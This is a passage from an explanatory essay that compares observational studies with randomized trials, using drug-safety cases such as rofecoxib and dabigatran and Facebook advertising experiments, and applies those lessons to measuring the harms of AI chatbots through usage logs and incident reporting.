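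Each criterion is sensible, but investigators who have seen which emulations failed will notice what the failures have in common, so the correlation of 0.93 may be higher than a new set of close emulations would achieve. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that three of the features (hospital starts, stopped therapies and delayed effects) could explain almost all the disagreement beyond chance. They selected those three by comparing 1,024 models on only 29 pairs of studies, so the fit may be partly luck.

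A fairer test is to predict the results of trials that have not finished. The team has done this for seven trials, and six now have results. Four of the predictions fell inside the trial's confidence interval, but one of those trials, PRONOUNCE, ended early with an interval so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any prediction would have fallen inside it. The two misses were GRADE, a diabetes trial that the team did not think it had imitated closely, and COBRRA-VTE, a comparison of two blood thinners that it thought it had. For COBRRA-VTE, the emulation gave 0.67 and the trial's result was 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63), so the team predicted the direction of the effect correctly but not its size.

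Three of the trials had delayed effects, which matter most for harms that build up slowly. The median follow-up on treatment was 24 to 36 months in these trials but only 4 to 18 months in the emulations, because patients in ordinary care stopped taking the same drugs sooner and the main analysis followed people only while they were on treatment. An analysis will miss an effect that takes two years to appear if most people leave the data after one. In DAPA-CKD, a kidney disease trial, the hazard ratio was 0.61, while the emulation gave 0.80 with an interval of 0.52 to 1.26, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

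### Less favourable tests

The investigators chose trials for which the insurance claims recorded the treatments, the outcome, the main eligibility criteria and the key confounders, and included enough patients. An agreement rate of 75% therefore applies only to questions that met these conditions, which many trials would not have met.

Agreement is lower in a broader collection. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a separate team (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 106 pairs from 49 published studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close emulations. Delayed effects were again associated with worse agreement, though the evidence for this was weaker after the team adjusted for the number of features it had tested. Researchers did nearly all of these emulations after the trials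 were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so even 0.58 may overstate the agreement.

Results from a cancer registry agreed with trials much less closely than those from insurance records. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, repeated 141 cancer trials in the National Cancer Database, which covers patients across the United States. After adjustment for recorded confounders, 70% of the registry's hazard ratios for survival fell inside the trial's confidence interval. This is weaker evidence of agreement than RCT-DUPLICATE's 66%, because many of the cancer trials were small, with a median of 396 patients, and small trials tend to have wide confidence intervals that are easier to fall inside. The correlation between the registry's hazard ratios and the trials' was only 0.26. For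 57 of the 92 trials with no significant difference in survival, the registry showed one.

Some of those 57 differences may be real effects that the trials were too small to detect, since the median registry analysis had 6,543 patients. But the registry did not record which cancer drugs patients received, or their ability to function day to day, which affects both their treatment and their survival. The analyses also counted survival from diagnosis, which risks immortal time bias because a patient who had surgery and then chemotherapy must have lived long enough to start the chemotherapy. Kumar and colleagues found no feature of the trials, including susceptibility to that bias, that predicted which results would agree.

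The Nurses' Health Study agreed with trials even less well. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, counted 2,007 associations in the abstracts of its publications. For breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis, they found trials of 19 of the factors the nurses' researchers had studied. They called two results concordant if the relative risks differed by no more than 0.15, and 9 of 48 comparisons met that standard. At least 20 of the 48 concern hormone therapy, so they are not independent evidence about how typical the hormone case is. Several others compare a nutrient in food or blood with a pill containing it. Even so, 29 of the 39 discordant results were more favourable in the observational study than in the trial, as one would expect if healthier women chose the healthier habits.

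A trial of calcium and vitamin D within the Women's Health Initiative removes many of these differences between studies. The investigators randomly assigned 36,282 women to the supplements or a placebo, but let them take supplements of their own as well. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (Bolland, Grey and colleagues, 2015) therefore makes two comparisons with the same population, measurements and years of follow-up. The first is between the treatment and placebo groups, among women who took no supplements of their own. The second is within the placebo group, between women who took their own supplements and women who took none.

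By the same 0.15 standard, the comparisons agreed for five of eight outcomes, including death and hip fracture. For heart attacks, the randomized comparison gave a hazard ratio of 1.20 (0.97 to 1.48), while matching users to non-users by propensity score gave 0.90 (0.68 to 1.19). Adjusting for far fewer variables gave 1.07, closer to the randomized result, so adding more recorded variables does not guarantee less bias. But the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain these differences, and the randomized hazard ratio in the full trial was only 1.06. The women who chose supplements were already taking them before follow-up began, so this was not a new-user comparison.

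### Measuring bias with drugs that do nothing

All these comparisons need a trial to check against. Negative controls, where researchers know there is no effect, can reveal bias without one. RCT-DUPLICATE used a few controls for most emulations, including some with a known effect, and 83% of the 35 results were as expected. But individual controls did not reliably show whether an emulation's main result was right. In the IMPACT emulation, the ratio for pneumonia, a negative control, was 1.09, close to the expected 1, although the main result was badly wrong.

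Researchers can measure how large the bias usually is by using dozens of controls. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2013) introduced this approach, called empirical calibration. It is now a standard tool of OHDSI, an international network for research on health records.

The researchers began with two published findings: that isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, causes liver injury, and that sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the upper gut. They reproduced them using similar data and three common study designs. A cohort study follows people who take a drug and people who do not. A case–control study compares past drug use in people with and without the illness. A self-controlled study compares periods on and off the drug in the same person.

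They then looked for drugs with no known link to either illness. A drug qualified if its label did not list the illness, a reference book on drug-induced disease did not name the drug as a cause, and a literature search found no study showing that it caused the illness. They ran the same designs on these drugs. Without bias, about 5% of the results should have been statistically significant.

| Design | Illness | Significant results for harmless drugs | After calibration |
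|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Liver injury | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Case–control | Gut bleeding | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
| Self-controlled | Gut bleeding | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

To calibrate a result, Schuemie and colleagues assumed that each study's bias comes from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t. They estimated m and t from the harmless drugs, allowing for the sampling error in each estimate. If a new study gives an estimate whose logarithm is y, with standard error s, the usual test divides y by s. The calibrated test uses

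z = (y − m) / √(t² + s²).

In the case–control design, m was 0.90 and t was 0.35. A typical harmless drug therefore had an odds ratio of about 2.5, the exponential of 0.90. Sertraline's odds ratio was 2.2 (1.9 to 2.5), which is overwhelming evidence of harm by the usual test. After calibration, its p-value was 0.71, because sertraline looked no worse than the harmless drugs. Isoniazid still differed significantly from its controls after calibration (p = 0.01).

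Calibrating confidence intervals takes an extra step, because bias may be larger or smaller when a drug has a real effect. Schuemie, Hripcsak and Ryan (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, modified negative controls to create artificial positive controls with a known effect. With these, their 95% intervals again contained the true value about 95% of the time. Researchers can instead assume that the bias does not depend on the effect, an option given in OHDSI's guide, *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*. Isoniazid's interval then widens from 2.7–6.0 to roughly 1.4–13. Sertraline's shifts to about 0.4–1.8, so an 80% increase in the odds of bleeding is still possible.

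More patients would reduce s but not t. Even with unlimited data, the case–control design could reliably detect a harmful drug only if the drug about doubled the odds of bleeding, and the cohort design only if the drug almost tripled the odds of liver injury. Schuemie and colleagues accept that calibration probably causes researchers to miss many more real effects. A better design would reduce this problem by making t smaller.

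Wang and Schneeweiss propose using a completed trial to calibrate a study of a related question. Researchers would first emulate the trial, such as one of a blood thinner after hip replacement. If the results agreed well enough, they would use the same data and design to study the related question, such as the same drug after knee replacement, and check whether the new result would still hold if it had the same kind of error as the first. This relies on the untestable assumption that the error is similar in both cases. An AI company could also run a trial on one model and use the result to check its monitoring of the next, but the assumption would be less plausible if the new model attracted different users.

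Calibration also requires controls that share the biases of the exposure under study. Schuemie and colleagues point out that the last digit of a person's zip code would be useless as a control, because nobody chooses it for reasons connected with health. Drug researchers can find suitable controls in decades of labels and published studies, but no comparable record exists for AI companions. Researchers could check whether people who use companions also have more appendicitis, which a chatbot cannot cause. But if lonely people have no more appendicitis than anyone else, researchers would see no difference even when loneliness badly confounded the comparison. Technology companies can instead compare their observational estimates with their own randomized experiments, as researchers did with advertising at Facebook.

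## Advertising at Facebook: usage logs checked against experiments

Facebook keeps unusually detailed logs, and for advertising they include the outcome, because advertisers put code on their own web pages that notifies Facebook when a user views a product, adds it to a basket or pays. Facebook also runs randomized experiments for advertisers who ask for them. Researchers can therefore check whether they would have reached the same answer from the logs alone as from an experiment with the same ad and the same people.

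Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, did this for 15 American campaigns from 2015, each aimed at between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook had randomly split each campaign's audience into a test group and a control group. Whenever the ad was about to appear to someone in the control group, Facebook instead showed the runner-up in the auction for that space, so the control group saw what it would have seen without the campaign.

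Because some people in the test group did not see the ad, Gordon and colleagues could also make an observational comparison. They ignored the control group, as if nobody had run an experiment, and compared the people in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not. These two groups differed for several reasons. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. Facebook's delivery system raised its bids for users it predicted would buy. Rival advertisers outbid the campaign for only some kinds of user.

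In one retailer's campaign, 0.045% of the test group and 0.033% of the control group made a purchase. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so the difference of 0.012 percentage points corresponds to about 0.033 points among those who saw it. Their purchase rate was 0.079%, and would have been about 0.046% without the ad. The ad's lift, the proportional increase in purchases among people who saw it, was 73% (49% to 103%).

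Among the people in the test group who did not see the ad, 0.025% made a purchase. Comparing them with the people who saw it gives a lift of 216%, three times the true figure. (Gordon and colleagues print 316%, which appears to be the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.) Matching users on age and gender gave 222%, which was no better. The most elaborate method, with the fullest set of variables, gave 74%, almost exactly the true figure.

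That success was not typical. In two other campaigns, the true lift was 2.4%. The closest adjusted estimate for one was 1,306%, while most of the adjusted estimates for the other implied that the ad had reduced purchases by roughly 6% to 14%. In half the campaigns, every method was wrong by a factor of about three, and an analyst with only the logs could not have known which ones.

### Propensity scores and double machine learning

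Most of these methods use propensity scores, as the drug emulations did. Here the score is a model's estimate of the probability that a user will see the ad. If two users were equally likely to see the ad and only one did, which one saw it should be a matter of chance, provided that the model included every confounder. The analyst can sort users into, say, 100 groups with similar scores instead of pairing them individually, and compare the purchase rates of those who saw the ad and those who did not within each group. The estimate is the average of these differences, weighted by how many people in each group saw the ad.

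Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts the outcome. Suppose the first model gives a user an 80% chance of seeing the ad and the second gives her a 3% chance of buying. If she sees the ad and buys, her exposure is 0.2 above the prediction and her purchase is 0.97 above it. In the simplest version, the analyst calculates these leftovers for every user and measures how closely they move together:

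effect = Σ (W − ê)(Y − ŷ) / Σ (W − ê)²

W is 1 for a user who saw the ad, Y is 1 for a user who made a purchase, and both are 0 otherwise. The two predictions are ê and ŷ, and the sums run over all users. The analyst splits the users into parts and makes the predictions for each part with models trained on the other parts, because a model that had memorised a user's purchase would leave no difference between Y and ŷ to analyse.

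This method is more flexible than older ones because the analyst can include thousands of variables and use models to fit their complicated effects. But a confounder that nobody recorded is missing from both predictions, so it affects both sets of leftovers and looks like an effect of the ad.

### Hundreds more experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tried both methods on 663 Facebook experiments, which together measured 1,673 outcomes. They had more than 5,000 variables, including users' interests and activity, their recent dealings with the advertiser, and Facebook's own estimate of how likely each user was to buy. These were the median lifts:

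| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity scores | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as paying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Individual estimates were further off than these medians suggest, because some were too high and others too low. In the published version of *Close Enough?* (2023), which has slightly different figures, the median gap between estimate and experiment was 115 percentage points for early steps, 107 for middle steps and 62 for final steps. Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the unadjusted comparison for about four outcomes in five, but it still differed significantly from that result for three-quarters of them.

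Gordon and Zettelmeyer worked part-time for Facebook to get access to the data, and Moakler is a Meta employee. But the result is unflattering to the company, because it means advertisers who rely on logs will usually overestimate how well Facebook's ads work.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it has a chance to show someone an ad, using predictions that it keeps updating. Most of the researchers' data on each user came from the Sunday before the campaign, and they had Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to buy only as of the first auction. Someone who starts shopping for a tent on Wednesday is more likely to see a tent ad on Thursday and more likely to buy a tent, but Sunday's data would not show that interest. Correcting for this would require a record of every auction, including the chance that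 the ad entered it, won it and appeared on the screen. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day and does not keep such records. The methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already visited the advertiser's site, but the errors were large for both.

### When the right variable was in the logs

Other researchers at Facebook had much more success with logs. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) studied whether people share a link because a friend has shared it. Facebook had randomly hidden some friends' posts, so the true effect was known. People who saw a friend's post were 6.8 times as likely to share the same link as people from whom Facebook had hidden it (0.130% against 0.019%).

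Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomized control group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend share the link. Without adjustment, seeing the post appeared to make people 28.5 times as likely to share, an overestimate of 320%. Adjusting for age and gender reduced the overestimate only to 231%, but adding one more variable, how often the user had recently shared links from the same website, reduced it to 31%. With about 3,700 variables, mostly on past sharing from other websites, the estimate was 7.4 times as likely, statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

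Some of these errors look larger on one measure than on another. The unadjusted estimate of 28.5 is far off as a ratio, but in absolute terms the estimated effect was 0.126 percentage points instead of 0.111, only 13% too high. Lift is also a ratio, so the advertising errors look worst where few people would have bought anyway. A monitor who wants to know how many people a chatbot harms may be able to tolerate an error that would make an estimate of relative risk useless.

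A likely reason for the better result is that people's taste in websites changes slowly, so what they shared in the past reflects most of what makes them both see a link and pass it on, whereas an intention to buy a tent can appear within a day. Eckles and Bakshy's results support this explanation, because for websites that few people had shared before, all the adjusted estimates were about as biased as the unadjusted one. This is a bad sign for monitoring AI, where many of the behaviours that matter are new or rare. When a user has a first mental health crisis, for example, the logs contain no record of an earlier one.

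Even within one product, usage logs can be adequate for estimating some effects but not others. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on at random for some computers, while other users could choose to turn it on. Those who chose it were heavier users. Carefully tuned models applied to the logs gave the right effect on a general measure of computer performance. For the measure that the feature was meant to change, the best estimate was a fall of 54%, when the true fall was 43%.

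The problem would not have shown up in a check that analysts often use, which is to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reduce an estimate to zero. By that test, the biased estimate looked very secure because the effect was so large, while the correct estimate for general performance looked fragile because the effect was tiny. A better warning was that the recorded variables could hardly predict the targeted outcome among users who had the feature. Adjusting for variables that do not predict an outcome is unlikely to remove the confounding.

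### What AI logs lack

An AI company is in a weaker position than Facebook was. Its users choose which model to use, what to use it for and when to stop. Someone may switch to a stronger model because the cheaper one has just failed, so the stronger model gets harder tasks and may show more failures in the logs. The logs also look the same whether a user stops because their problem is solved or because they are in hospital. Facebook received purchase data through the advertisers' code for everyone in the audience, including people who never saw the ad. An AI company has no equivalent source of data on people who don't use its models, or on what happens in its users' lives outside the logs.

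The system's own actions can also prevent people from observing the outcomes they need to judge it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with people who monitor such systems at banks, online shops and technology firms. Participants in three of the groups described this problem, for example in recommendation systems, which never record how users would have responded to content they were not shown. Similarly, if a chatbot ends every conversation that looks dangerous, its logs cannot show how many would have been harmless.

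This is a failure of positivity, or overlap, the requirement that every kind of user has some chance of each exposure. If X stands for the recorded characteristics, then

0 < P(exposed | X) < 1 for every value of X.

If a company sends everyone it believes to be under 18 to a more cautious model, nobody can learn from the logs how the ordinary model would affect those users, because they have no chance of getting it. An analyst could compare them with adults on the ordinary model, but would have to assume that teenagers and adults respond alike. Adding more users would not help, because all the new teenagers would get the cautious model too.

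Gordon and colleagues point out that better targeting makes this problem worse. If an algorithm decided exactly who sees an ad, and the analyst had all of its inputs, every propensity score would be 0 or 1 and no exposed users could be matched with similar unexposed ones. The methods depend on accidents, such as a user going hiking without internet access or not scrolling far enough to reach the ad. When some users have almost no chance of being in one of the two groups, analysts can drop them. Young and Dillon dropped 32% of their observational sample, mostly people very unlikely to turn the feature on. The estimate then applies only to the users who remain, and for an AI company, those dropped might be the most vulnerable.

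### Outages, bans and updates

Logs are much better evidence when something outside the users' control suddenly changes what they have access to, which researchers call a natural experiment. If a server fails, the people who lose their chatbot did not choose to, so researchers can compare them with similar people whose service kept working. If a company replaces a model overnight, it can compare the replies just before and just after, when the users and their tasks are nearly the same. This works best for effects that appear at once, such as a rise in flattering replies.

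The timing of the change must be unrelated to how users were already faring. A company that withdraws a model because complaints have peaked will probably see complaints fall, even if the model did not cause them. Something else may change at the same time. Since New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk scores to help decide which defendants to hold before trial, pretrial detention has fallen by 67%. But Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that such successes are hard to separate from broader reforms in how prosecutors work.

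Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a better natural experiment. On 31 March 2023 the Italian government banned the chatbot over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares the weekly activity of users in Italy with that of similar users in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban.

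An invented example shows why the other countries are necessary. Suppose Italian programmers made 20 changes to their code per week before the ban and 21 during it. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that losing ChatGPT made them slightly more productive. But suppose French programmers, who kept ChatGPT, went from 20 to 24 over the same weeks because it was a busy season for software everywhere. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the French change from the Italian one:

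(21 − 20) − (24 − 20) = −3.

The ban led Italian programmers to make three fewer changes a week, but the before-and-after comparison showed an increase. The same comparison using the real figures could instead exaggerate the ban's harm, because Easter fell nine days into the ban. Programmers in all three countries presumably worked less that week, so subtracting the change in French or Portuguese output should remove most of the holiday's effect.

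The method assumes that without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in the comparison countries. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether activity in the countries followed the same trend in the months before the ban, and whether the gap closed once Italians had ChatGPT back. The outcome data also has to come from a source other than the product. GitHub kept recording Italian programmers' activity during the ban, when OpenAI's logs would have contained nothing about them.

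Italian programmers could still use AI during the ban. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked, and programmers had several ways around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a sizable but short-lived fall in output and attributes the recovery to users getting around the ban, citing data on Tor, software that hides a user's location. Comparing whole countries therefore probably understates the effect of losing ChatGPT entirely, much like an intention-to-treat analysis of a trial in which many participants ignored their assignment.

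A short ban also measures the effect of losing a tool, which may be very different from the effect of having used it for years. A programmer whose skills have declined through long reliance on a chatbot would do badly in the first weeks without it. In the comparison, the whole drop in output would look like a benefit of the chatbot, even though part of it came from the skills the programmer lost by using it.

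## Rofecoxib: what reports of harm can and cannot show

Traditional drug monitoring depends on someone suspecting a problem, unlike Facebook's logs, which record purchases regardless. A doctor or patient who thinks a drug has caused an illness reports it to the regulator or the manufacturer, and analysts look for patterns in the reports. Regulators call this spontaneous reporting, and several proposals for monitoring AI copy it. Spontaneous reporting failed badly with rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx.

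Merck introduced rofecoxib in 1999, mainly for arthritis, as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*).

*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes an early warning from VIGOR, a Merck trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on a high dose of rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach and gut injuries as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. But 0.5% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck argued that naproxen was preventing them. From April 2002, the US label mentioned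 the heart attacks. Graham (2004), a senior drug safety official at the FDA, told a US Senate committee that this had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

The trial that ended sales of rofecoxib, APPROVe, was designed to test whether the drug stopped bowel polyps from growing back. Its investigators randomly assigned 1,287 people to rofecoxib and 1,299 to a placebo for three years. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues) reports that 46 people in the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

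Bresalier and colleagues also reported that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months, which would mean that short courses were safe. This was weak evidence because there were only 72 events in the whole trial. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed people after they stopped treatment. It found a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73), which did not change much over time. A pooled analysis of Merck's trials, summarised by the American family doctors' association AAFP, found excess heart attacks in short trials as well as long ones.

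### How many people were harmed

Estimates of the harm vary widely. Graham led a study of patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care provider, and an early report of it estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He considered this far too low, and got 88,000 to 139,000 when he used the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe instead.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest the worldwide total could be 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. They appear to have multiplied 80 million users by APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. But people in APPROVe were followed for 2.4 years on average, and many ordinary patients took rofecoxib only briefly. In the team's own British data, about 30% of the current users in the comparison group had been taking it for a month or less. Graham's estimates are more believable, though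 even they differ by a factor of five.

### Why no single case stood out

At the rates in APPROVe, a family doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would see about three heart attacks or similar events among them in four years, and one or two of those would have happened without the drug. The drug adds roughly one event every three years, and nothing distinguishes that event from the others. Many of these patients are old and have arthritis, which also raises the risk of heart disease, so the doctor can already explain a heart attack by age or arthritis.

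Thalidomide harmed fewer people but in a much more recognisable way. Graham gives an estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 children born with defects between 1957 and 1961 after their mothers took it during pregnancy. Many had missing or severely shortened limbs. These defects are normally so rare that two or three cases in one hospital would make a doctor ask what the mothers had taken. Even so, the drug stayed on the market for about four years.

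In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of reports from more than 100 countries. They found no report of an acute heart attack on rofecoxib before the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after approval. The number of reports reached their threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. They eventually counted 2,422 reports. Of those heart attacks, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but doctors, patients and perhaps lawyers reported them afterwards, once the danger was in the news. The search used only three narrow medical terms, so it may have missed some earlier reports, but it is unlikely to have missed thousands.

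### Comparing reports with other reports

Analysts who have only reports usually ask whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This is disproportionality analysis. Here is an invented database:

| | Heart attack reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 98,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

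PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 2% = 1.5.

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 / 970) / (2,000 / 98,000) = 1.52.

The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)],

which here runs from 1.05 to 2.19. Patadia and colleagues used a related statistic that pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1, and they required the lower end of its interval to reach 2. By a standard like that, these 30 heart attacks would not count as a signal.

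Now suppose that the 30 reports are of babies born with missing limbs, and that there are only 20 such reports among the 100,000 for other drugs. The PRR is 3% divided by 0.02%, or 150. The suspected drug has the same number of reports as before, but the problem is now obvious without statistics.

Neither ratio measures risk, because the table doesn't contain the number of people who took the drug. Both ratios also depend on how many reports the drug gets for other side effects. If it also caused a rash and doctors sent in 1,000 reports of it, heart attacks would fall to 1.5% of the drug's reports and the PRR would fall to 0.75, as if the drug protected the heart.

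Most cases are missing from the table. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. A constant rate of under-reporting would distort the ratio little, but the rate changes with publicity. If a news story prompted doctors to report 60 more past heart attacks in patients who had taken the drug, the PRR would rise from 1.5 to 4.2 without any change in patients' health.

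Analysts can adjust for some differences between reports. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* covers more than six million VigiBase reports and adjusts for age, sex, region and other drugs that affect bleeding. It finds that bleeding appears more often in reports naming both gemcitabine, a cancer drug, and the blood thinner warfarin than expected from the separate patterns for the two drugs, with an ROR of 1.31 (1.07 to 1.60). That is a reason to investigate, but no adjustment can show how many patients took both drugs and did not bleed.

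### What medical records could have added

Medical records include patients who took a drug and stayed well, so researchers can calculate rates from them. Patadia and colleagues found that European health records up to the third quarter of 2000 already showed 4.5 times as many heart attacks during rofecoxib use as without it. That was four years before the signal in VigiBase. They did not adjust for confounding, and the ratio later settled at around 2, so some of the early excess may have been due to which patients were taking the drug. They also note that getting access to the data could have taken six months to a year.

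Moslemzadeh and colleagues did a similar analysis of British family doctors' records. They first compared heart patients with similar people who had also been prescribed rofecoxib at some point. Current use was associated with 18% more heart attacks, strokes and heart failure than past use, and the association was statistically significant after three years of sales. They then compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with the same patient's earlier use. This gave an 83% increase, which was significant after two years. But rofecoxib was becoming more popular, so patients were more likely to be taking it in the later period regardless of its effect on their hearts, which could have inflated the result.

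Both teams knew which drug and which illness to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to pick this pair out of thousands, and VIGOR had already provided a warning, which Merck explained away by saying that naproxen protected the heart. Records were perhaps more useful for testing that explanation. In Graham's Kaiser study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), naproxen users had slightly higher odds of heart disease than people who had stopped taking painkillers of this type (odds ratio 1.14, 1.00 to 1.30), which is hard to reconcile with strong protection. The odds of heart disease were 1.59 times as high for rofecoxib users as for users of celecoxib, its main competitor (1.10 to 2.32).

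That study took nearly three years. Graham told the senators that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, which often required studies too large to run. He described the statistics imprecisely, since a significance test does not give the probability that a drug is harmful. But he was right that a standard designed to screen out useless drugs can leave harmful ones on the market.

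### Dabigatran: too many reports

Spontaneous reports can also exaggerate a harm. The FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. All blood thinners cause bleeding, so the agency expected some reports of it. But *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes an unusually high rate, higher than for warfarin over the same period. Yet RE-LY, the main trial comparing the two drugs, had found no significant difference in bleeding.

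The FDA then looked at insurance claims. The rate of bleeding in the stomach and gut was 1.6 per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin, according to a summary by Britain's National Health Service, *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel*. The three FDA officials concluded that the surge in reports was "stimulated reporting" (quoted in Journal Watch, 2013). Doctors watch a new drug closely and report what they see, but few would report another bleed on warfarin, whose dangers are well known.

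They were right about bleeding overall but wrong about bleeding in the gut. In the same NHS summary, the pooled trials show 41% more gut bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin (28% to 55%). The officials acknowledged in the trade magazine MM+M (2013) that the claims analysis had not adjusted for confounding. Patients switching to a new drug may well have been healthier. When the FDA (2014) matched more than 134,000 elderly patients on their recorded characteristics, the result agreed with the trials. Dabigatran users had fewer strokes, fewer deaths and about a third as many bleeds inside the skull, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut.

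The false alarm may have harmed patients too. Doctors prescribed a rival drug, rivaroxaban, two to three times as often as dabigatran. Graham, who was by then studying blood thinners, suggested in MDedge that this was partly because of the many reports about dabigatran. His team compared almost 119,000 Medicare patients and found substantially more bleeding on rivaroxaban than on dabigatran.

### Incident reporting for AI

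*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI. It reviews reporting schemes for medicines, transport and computer security, and recommends that governments require developers to report a short, clearly defined list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users and companies that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. Legal protection would encourage people to report. Existing agencies would handle reports in their own fields, so a report of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA.

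Gailmard and colleagues want the compulsory list to be short because vague criteria would bring an agency too many trivial reports. This makes sense, but it leaves unfamiliar harms to voluntary reporting, where they themselves expect under-reporting. They also suggest that reports could show that some harms are less common than people feared. Rofecoxib is a strong counterexample, because in mid-2003 an analyst relying on VigiBase could have noted that it contained no reports of acute heart attacks with the drug.

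*Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance* argues for adapting drug surveillance to medical AI. The comparison with drugs works better for medical AI than for chatbots, because a hospital can record which patients' scans an AI system read and what happened to them, and so count the patients exposed as well as those harmed. The hospital also needs to record the software version, because an AI system, unlike a drug's formula, may change from one month to the next.

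The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident as soon as they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of it. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. Under either law, a company whose chatbot made its users slightly lonelier would have no incident to report, and establishing that the chatbot was the cause would take a study.

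### Which AI harms would stand out

Reports of harm from AI have a major advantage over reports of harm from drugs, because a chatbot user can attach the conversation. A doctor who reports a heart attack usually has nothing to attach that shows whether the drug contributed to it. The conversation is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of what the user would have done without the chatbot.

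| Harm | Common without AI? | What a report could show | Can reports catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tells a user to stop taking prescribed medicine | No | The chatbot's advice | Yes |
| AI that writes up doctors' appointments keeps getting medication schedules wrong | Isolated errors are | The faulty note | Yes, if several doctors report the same error |
| Suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot | Suicide is | The chatbot's replies | The bad replies, but not their effect |
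| Doctors who rely on AI miss slightly more diagnoses | Yes | An ordinary mistake | No |
| Users become slightly lonelier | Yes | Very little | No |

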